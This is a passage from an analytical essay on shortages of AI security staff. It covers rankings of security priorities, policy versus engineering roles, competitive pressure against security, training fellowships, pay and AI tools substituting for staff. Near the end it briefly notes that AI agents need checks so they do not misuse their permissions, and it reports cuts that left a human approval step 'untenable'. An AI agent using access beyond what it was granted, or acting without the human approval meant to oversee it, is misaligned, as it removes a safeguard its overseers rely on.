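A national deterrence strategy ranked first in importance. It would set out how the US would respond, for example with sanctions, if another state stole model weights or sabotaged AI systems. Most of the plan would be secret, but a shorter public warning would address potential attackers. Gekker and colleagues say that no government office is responsible for this. Think tanks could study the legal options and how rivals would react, but only senior officials could lead the work. Hiring more researchers would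 help with the preparation, but those officials would still have to decide.

Its first place also depends heavily on the scoring. The researchers converted the ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into –10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given participants, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. Participants could skip projects. If all the ratings were whole numbers, the published averages and spreads are precise enough to reconstruct the votes, which I used to calculate the plain averages below.

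| Project | Published importance score | Plain average out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 4.00 |
| Sharing intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | 4.33 |
| Permission rules for AI agents | 46.00 | 4.25 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 4.36 |
| Public-private partnerships | 38.50 | 4.17 |
| AI security standards | 32.50 | 3.93 |

Only nine people rated the deterrence strategy, giving it four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and one 2. Eleven rated confidential computing, giving it four 5s and seven 4s. Confidential computing scored lower, even though nobody rated it below 4, because its four 5s were averaged over more people. On plain averages, at least six other projects would have ranked above the deterrence strategy. The conversion may reflect what participants meant by a 5, but a ranking that changes so easily is weak evidence that deterrence matters more than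 engineering.

Overall, the results support policy work. Nine of the final 18 priorities concern strategy or cooperation between government and industry. Seven of these nine rank among the ten most cost-effective priorities, but only three rank among the ten most important. The participants seem to have considered much policy work relatively cheap and neglected, and several technical projects more important but harder.

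Irregular's commercial interest in the agenda also matters here. Three of the 12 authors work for the company, and its researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. Public-private partnerships and security standards, two of the recommendations that could bring it business, are central to the argument for policy roles. RAND's reviewers were told to check whether the method favoured authors with such interests. No such commercial interest is disclosed for the deterrence strategy, though the agenda names RAND, where several of the authors work, as a neutral organisation that could lead the development of standards.

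More fundamentally, participants ranked projects without saying how many people each one needed or whether employers could find them. Standards could score highly whether there was a severe shortage of standards writers or a dozen qualified writers were looking for paid work.

### Missing builders

Chaver divides progress in AI security into three stages. A policy research group identifies a problem and proposes a solution, a technical organisation turns the proposal into something usable, and companies adopt it through sales, industry standards or regulation. Chaver considers the research stage the most mature, with several groups producing well-received work. Outside the AI companies, organisations that could build what these groups propose are underdeveloped, and often none exist.

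A non-profit could fill the gap by developing technology for anyone to use, a consultancy by building prototypes to order, or a startup by developing and selling a finished product. All of them would need security engineers who understand AI systems, and people who know the frontier companies well enough to design something those companies could use.

If Chaver is right, hiring more think-tank researchers would mostly add to the backlog of unbuilt proposals. One reply is that good research makes building easier by breaking a vague goal into problems engineers can solve. Chaver agrees that this work is valuable and says the research groups can use more people, but does not rank research as the field's biggest shortage.

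However, Chaver also finds many gaps in the adoption stage. Few industry meetings address these problems, and few technical standards are ready for legislators to use. The field needs people who can draft standards and laws, and people who can explain a problem to congressional staff or regulators and revise the proposal after hearing their objections. Chaver therefore lists people skilled in policy or industry advocacy, including standards writers, among the scarcest talent, along with security and AI infrastructure engineers.

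The term "policy roles" thus covers both the stage Chaver thinks is in the best shape and much of the work in a stage with many gaps. The case for a bottleneck is much stronger for people who write standards and win support for them than for people who write reports.

The standards writers have to wait for the builders only on some rules. Thiergart and colleagues want every AI chip that handles model weights to resist physical tampering, which is impossible until someone makes such chips. Their rules for escorting visitors and vetting staff need no new technology, so a lack of people to write those rules and get them adopted could well be what holds companies back.

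### Speed and competition

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, offered a different explanation. According to AsiaOne, DePue wrote that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from the country's greatest adversaries. On this view, companies lack a reason to accept delays more than they lack advice or staff.

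OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that the programme is working. DePue's post is one former employee's opinion, but it fits the complaints of Reuters' other sources. Anthropic similarly argues in its safety policy that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. This argument also gives Anthropic an excuse for weakening its own promise. Williams and Freund, who at first criticised the change, agree that the problem is real.

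Suppose two competing companies would each lose three months by moving from SL3 to SL4. If both move, neither falls behind, but if only one does, the other gains a three-month lead. Each company may then decide to stay at SL3 whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that they both had SL4. Training more security engineers would not change this unless they could shorten the delay.

Supporters of policy work can reply that a rule binding both companies would remove the disadvantage of going first. But someone with the power to impose the rule has to want it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, thinks sufficient regulation does not look likely. If he is right, the bottleneck is political support, and extra policy staff would help only if they could increase it.

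Political support can also appear suddenly. The June 2026 executive order, for example, left agencies almost no time to recruit. When that happens, the number of people who can already write a workable rule may limit what a government can do, even if those people had little influence a month earlier.

If a shortage of policy writers were the main constraint, we would expect companies to have adopted the measures already published and to be waiting for more. RAND published its SL4 measures in 2024, yet the latest estimate puts frontier companies at about SL3, and Anthropic will not commit to reaching SL4 unilaterally. Two years may be too short to reach SL4, but Anthropic's refusal to commit suggests that the problem is incentives.

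For SL5, however, the first draft standard appeared only in 2026 and still has gaps, so a company that wanted to reach SL5 now would not have complete instructions. A lack of standards writers may therefore be one constraint at SL5, alongside missing technology and high cost.

### Who would pay for the posts

Others may object that few policy posts are funded. 80,000 Hours says that government jobs are only a small share of the AI security field, and many think-tank jobs depend on grants. Chaver says that policy research groups can absorb more people, but this could mean that they have money for new posts or only that they have plenty of useful work. If they have the work but not the money, training more candidates would not meet the need.

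Hiring more policy staff would be cheap by the industry's standards. If a policy expert costs $250,000 a year, 20 new posts would cost $5 million a year, or 0.5% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. Meserole says the Frontier Model Forum has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations, so the companies already fund work on a similar scale. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also commit to a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals. That could fund some of the posts that are needed, although not necessarily policy ones.

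A shortage of grantmakers could hold back other hiring. Suppose a foundation has $20 million for AI security but only one specialist, who can assess $5 million of proposals a year. The other $15 million would go unspent even if there were good applicants, and hiring a second specialist would create jobs elsewhere in the field. 80,000 Hours says that these specialists need to understand the issues but do not need grantmaking experience, which should make the posts easier to fill than those for senior standards writers.

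AI companies could easily pay for more standards writers, but they would also have to follow the resulting standards. A writer they pay may find it harder to propose rules that the companies consider too expensive.

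## Ways to enlarge the supply of people

Funding new posts helps only if suitable people fill them, and hiring from another employer in the same field just moves the vacancy. The fairest way to judge a remedy is therefore to count the people it brings in who would not otherwise have done this work. None of the programmes described here appears to publish that number, and most don't publish enough data to estimate it.

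### Retraining experienced security staff

The AI Security Bootcamp, a small training programme, began in London in August 2025 with a four-week course that taught security to AI researchers and engineers. Its second course, held in Singapore eight months later, lasted seven days and was for security professionals with at least five years of hands-on experience and no required knowledge of AI. Participants were to study the basics of machine learning beforehand and spend the week attacking and defending AI systems, with sessions on protecting weights and on the physical security of data centres. The *Opportunities Board*, a list of jobs and courses from the effective altruism movement, advertised another seven-day course in Las Vegas for the same audience. The change of audience fits the view that security experts retrain faster than AI researchers, but it may also reflect how few professionals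 can spare a month.

The Singapore course had 10 to 12 places. Three such courses a year would train about 35 people, roughly as many as Chaver thinks are working to protect weights and algorithms from theft. If a third of the trainees moved into that work, the number of people doing it would grow by about a third in a year. But the organisers do not appear to have published how many people applied or what participants did next, so the share who move could be close to zero. A week is also too short to learn a new speciality. A network engineer who hears about confidential computing for one day can apply sensibly for a job that involves it, but can't yet design such a system.

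Heron, which advises security professionals on moving into AI security, also runs a research fellowship. According to the listing *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, experienced people work remotely in small teams for four months, at 8 to 30 hours a week (roughly 140 to 520 hours in total), and produce a report or prototype with help from expert advisers. The stipends are only $1,000 to $2,000 per stage, so most participants presumably keep their jobs, and their employers don't lose them during the fellowship. Future employers can judge participants by the report or prototype. Heron has apparently not published its cohort sizes or results either.

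Transition grants pay people while they prepare for a new career. Chaver recommends Coefficient Giving's grants to people who think they can contribute but have no particular job or project in mind, and to those preparing to start an organisation. Horizon (2026) offers similar support to mid-career professionals who need money and contacts while they move into AI policy over 3 to 12 months.

How much such support helps depends on a person's current salary. In summer 2026, IAPS paid senior fellows $22,000 and other fellows $15,000 for a full-time policy fellowship of about 12 weeks. An engineer on $320,000 a year would earn about $74,000 in that time, and so would give up $52,000 by taking the senior stipend. An official on $120,000 would give up less than $6,000. Stipends of this size are therefore much more likely to attract officials and academics than hardware engineers.

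These grants also conflict somewhat with 80,000 Hours' advice that experienced security people should apply for jobs right away. If employers will hire them immediately, a grant only delays the move. A grant is more useful to someone whose job does not exist yet, such as a security engineer who wants to found one of the organisations that Chaver says are missing. No results from Coefficient Giving's grants seem to be public.

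### Fellowships for newcomers

Many more programmes train people at the start of their careers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from April 2026, forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in AI safety that year. AI safety is the wider field of preventing serious harm from AI, and security is a small part of it. Many of the fellowships accept less than 3% of applicants. If all of them accepted 3%, 2,250 places would mean 75,000 applications. Although many people apply to several programmes, there is clearly no shortage of willing beginners.

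The review found very few programmes that develop security staff, even though nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board asked for security skills. 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list, so the share among all jobs at those companies is probably lower.

MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, gives its fellows a $19,200 stipend, free housing and a mentor. MATS says that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but this figure doesn't show how many people the programme added to the field. If half of the people it narrowly rejected also found work in the field, the programme could take credit for only 25% of its fellows, or about 30 people in a cohort of 120. MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies. It warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer, and that the replies give only their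 own opinions of what the programme did for them.

Anthropic reports that more than 40% of the first group in its fellowship later joined the company full-time, which is good evidence that a fellowship can work as a hiring route. However, most of that group's published topics concerned how models behave, such as whether they act against their users, rather than how to stop people stealing them. Anthropic added AI security to the fellowship's subjects for 2026.

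### Why beginners don't fill senior posts

Beginners lack the five to eight years of experience that many of the advertised jobs require, and they need supervision from senior staff, who are already scarce. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 for MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*. He found that even organisations with money could not take on many beginners, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few before the mentoring suffers. MATS has about 100 mentors for each cohort of 120.

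If an experienced engineer can properly supervise two beginners, ten can take on 20. If fellowships then train 100 people, 80 of them will have no supervisor, and training 200 would leave 180 without one. Hiring one more experienced engineer would add that engineer and make room for two more beginners.

Most of Teichman's interviews were about technical safety research, so they are indirect evidence about security teams. But 80,000 Hours also says that AI security has far more junior than senior people, and that anyone who can manage the juniors well is especially useful. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that research managers, who are among the hardest people to find, don't need to be great researchers. A good manager from a bank's security department might therefore do more for the field than another class of beginners.

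Scarce supervision also makes employers cautious about hiring. According to MATS Research, they rely heavily on references from people they trust, and often find a three-month project too short to tell who can work independently. Some would prefer four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. Others want mentors to write standardised evaluations. These changes would help employers find good people faster, but would not increase the number of people with eight years of experience.

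Training beginners is still worthwhile because today's beginners are the only source of new mid-career specialists in the 2030s. If every employer leaves that training to others, the present shortage will last longer.

### Placements in government

Horizon created its AI Rapid Response Fellowship in June 2026 to put experienced people into federal offices quickly. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes two levels of fellowship, both open only to US citizens. Fellows typically have two to six or more years of relevant experience and earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more. Senior fellows typically have at least 10 to 15 years and earn at least $250,000. Both salary ranges start above the limit of about $163,000 for a federal expert appointment.

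The placements last one year, according to fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026). Since the highest clearances can take a year or more, a fellow who had to apply for one could spend the whole placement waiting. Horizon therefore prefers people who have held a clearance before. It also says some of the work at the Department of Energy, CAISI and the Treasury is unclassified. Horizon's preference means some recruits will probably be former officials, in which case the government is recovering expertise it once had.

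Applications closed on 22 July, but Horizon does not appear to have announced how many fellows it chose or where they work. According to Horizon's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, its older fellowship has placed more than 80 people since 2022, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy, and planned to place 35 more in 2026. Horizon (2026) reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government work. Horizon picks people who want such careers, so some would have entered them anyway, but the figure suggests that few leave the field after their placement.

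Thirty-five people would be far too few to replace those who left CISA, but two or three would make a real difference at an office as small as CAISI. Horizon says that some agencies with important tasks under the June directives have at most a handful of people working on AI.

The ordinary fellowship is slower and pays less. Horizon asked for applications by August 2026 for jobs that start in 2027 and pay from $78,000 to more than $190,000.

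Outside funding for placements may also give funders influence over policy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon fellows have worked on export controls for AI chips, a policy that many effective altruists support. Many others also support export controls, so this doesn't show that the fellows changed anything. But officials who depend on one funder for their AI expertise may hear only a narrow range of advice. Publishing who pays for each fellow would help others judge that risk.

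### Higher pay and the movement of staff

An employer with money can fill a post much faster by raising pay than by training someone, but this may not enlarge the supply. Suppose there are 100 counterintelligence specialists, 60 in government and 40 in companies. If the companies raise salaries and fill their vacancies with 15 people from government, the agencies then have 15 vacancies and there are still 100 specialists.

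When AI companies hire from government security agencies, they may lose some of what they gain. They rely on the agencies for warnings about foreign spies and may soon rely on them for vetting, and an agency that loses 15 of its 60 people to the companies will do both more slowly. But the companies hold the secrets that spies want, so those 15 may do more good there than they did in government. Which effect is larger depends on what each person was doing before.

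Nobody seems to publish figures on how many AI security staff move between government and companies. Three AI companies hired at least 71 counterintelligence specialists in 2026. These specialists may have come straight from the FBI, or they may have left it years earlier and been working as consultants. Someone who came out of retirement for a high salary would add to the supply, as would someone who had lost a job. Because fewer cybersecurity posts are being advertised and many people are leaving CISA, an AI company or agency can now hire some experienced people without creating a vacancy elsewhere.

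Over a longer period, higher pay increases the total number of security specialists. A network engineer may learn firmware security if it pays $100,000 more, and a tired investigator may put off retirement. But advertised salaries at frontier companies are already far above those in most security jobs, and learning such a speciality takes years, so in the short run another rise would mostly move existing specialists between employers.

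Some AI company experts work inside government without changing employer. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* repeats a report that about six Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA, where they adapt the company's Mythos model for operations that could include attacks on foreign networks. If the report is correct, some of the expertise Anthropic lends the government goes into hacking with AI rather than protecting AI systems.

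### AI as a substitute for staff

AI models can now do a good deal of security work. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their software. By about June 2026 the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to The Next Web, including some that had gone undetected through decades of human review. About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries were taking part. Anthropic observed that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

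A specialist might need ten working days to find a serious flaw and one more to check it, fix it and test the repair. If a model does the searching, the specialist can deal with one flaw every day instead of one every 11 days. But if the model finds 50 flaws a day, the backlog grows by 49 a day, so the employer wants to hire more specialists even though each one is now 11 times as productive.

The unfixed flaws existed before anyone knew about them, but they are more urgent now because attackers have similar tools. In May 2026 Google confirmed the first known case of a criminal using an AI model to find an unreported flaw and then exploiting it. CISA has since ordered civilian agencies to deal with the most dangerous flaws within three days. SANS's *SEC595*, a course on AI for security staff, likewise puts more weight on patching quickly and on limiting how far an intruder can get.

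AI helps with fixing too, as OpenAI's security sprint showed. Models can also sort alerts, search logs and draft reports. People still have to decide whether a patch will break something else, when to restart a system that customers are using, and what to do about an old machine that everyone is afraid to change. AI agents also create new work, because each one needs permissions and somebody has to check that it doesn't misuse them.

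AI tools seem to help experienced people most. Teichman's interviewees said that senior engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept code that colleagues later have to rewrite. Their organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If they are right, companies will need fewer staff overall, but experienced staff will be harder to replace and beginners will lose some of the jobs in which they used to learn. However, the interviews took place in late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so their code may need less correction from anyone.

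An employer may also rely on AI because too few people are left to check its results. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" after staff cuts. For a security team, this would mean letting AI agents act without human approval, which saves labour but removes a safeguard.

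#### Interviews, vetting and negotiation

AI saves less time when the work depends on another person's cooperation. An engineer who had a strange encounter at a conference might report it to an investigator they know and trust, but not to a chatbot that records every word. A model could prepare the questions, compare the answers with travel records and point out contradictions. The company would still need someone to decide whether to suspend the engineer and to defend that decision to a lawyer or a court.

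In vetting, AI can read documents quickly but can't supply the intelligence files that companies have no right to see. In the earlier example, a company that reviews 2,000 employees a year at ten hours each needs about a dozen staff. If six of those ten hours go on reading records and AI cuts them to one, each review takes five hours and the company needs about six staff. Even if AI made the reading instant, the other four hours of each review would remain.

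AI can also speed up only part of a negotiation. A model can draft a security standard overnight and predict the objections to it, but a faster draft doesn't much shorten the time people need to make commitments they will have to answer for later. An AI company accepts a rule because its executives agree to take on the burden, and an agency shares secrets because its officials trust the recipients.

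### Designs that need fewer people

A company can also arrange its work so that it needs fewer guards, investigators and vetting staff. The most obvious step is to give fewer people access to the weights. If the company in the example above had to vet only 300 people instead of 2,000, the work would fall from 20,000 hours a year to 3,000, which two people could do without help from AI. The company would also have fewer accounts to monitor and fewer employees whom a foreign intelligence service would want to approach.

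If a company restricted access to its model weights, researchers would need a system that lets them experiment on the weights without copying them, and engineers would have to keep it working as the research changes. Building the system would take scarce engineering time once but save investigators' time every year, so it is more worthwhile for a company with thousands of researchers than for one with fifty. Restricting access also does little to protect training methods, which many more people need to know.

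A company can also reduce the staff it needs by housing its machines in fewer red zones. Under the SL5 draft standard, each red zone that operates day and night needs more than eight people at the highest level of vetting. Three zones would need more than 24, so a company that put the same machines into one zone could save about 16 posts. However, a single fire or saboteur could then reach all its equipment.

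Chaver considers formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, a promising route to very high security. The proof rules out whole classes of flaws in advance, so far fewer people are needed to patch software. But the specification can still be wrong, and few people know how to write a good one, so the method requires a small number of rarer experts. Chaver estimates that 120 to 150 people already work on securing AI-written code, by formal verification and other methods, about as many as work on the five problems Chaver considers most neglected combined.
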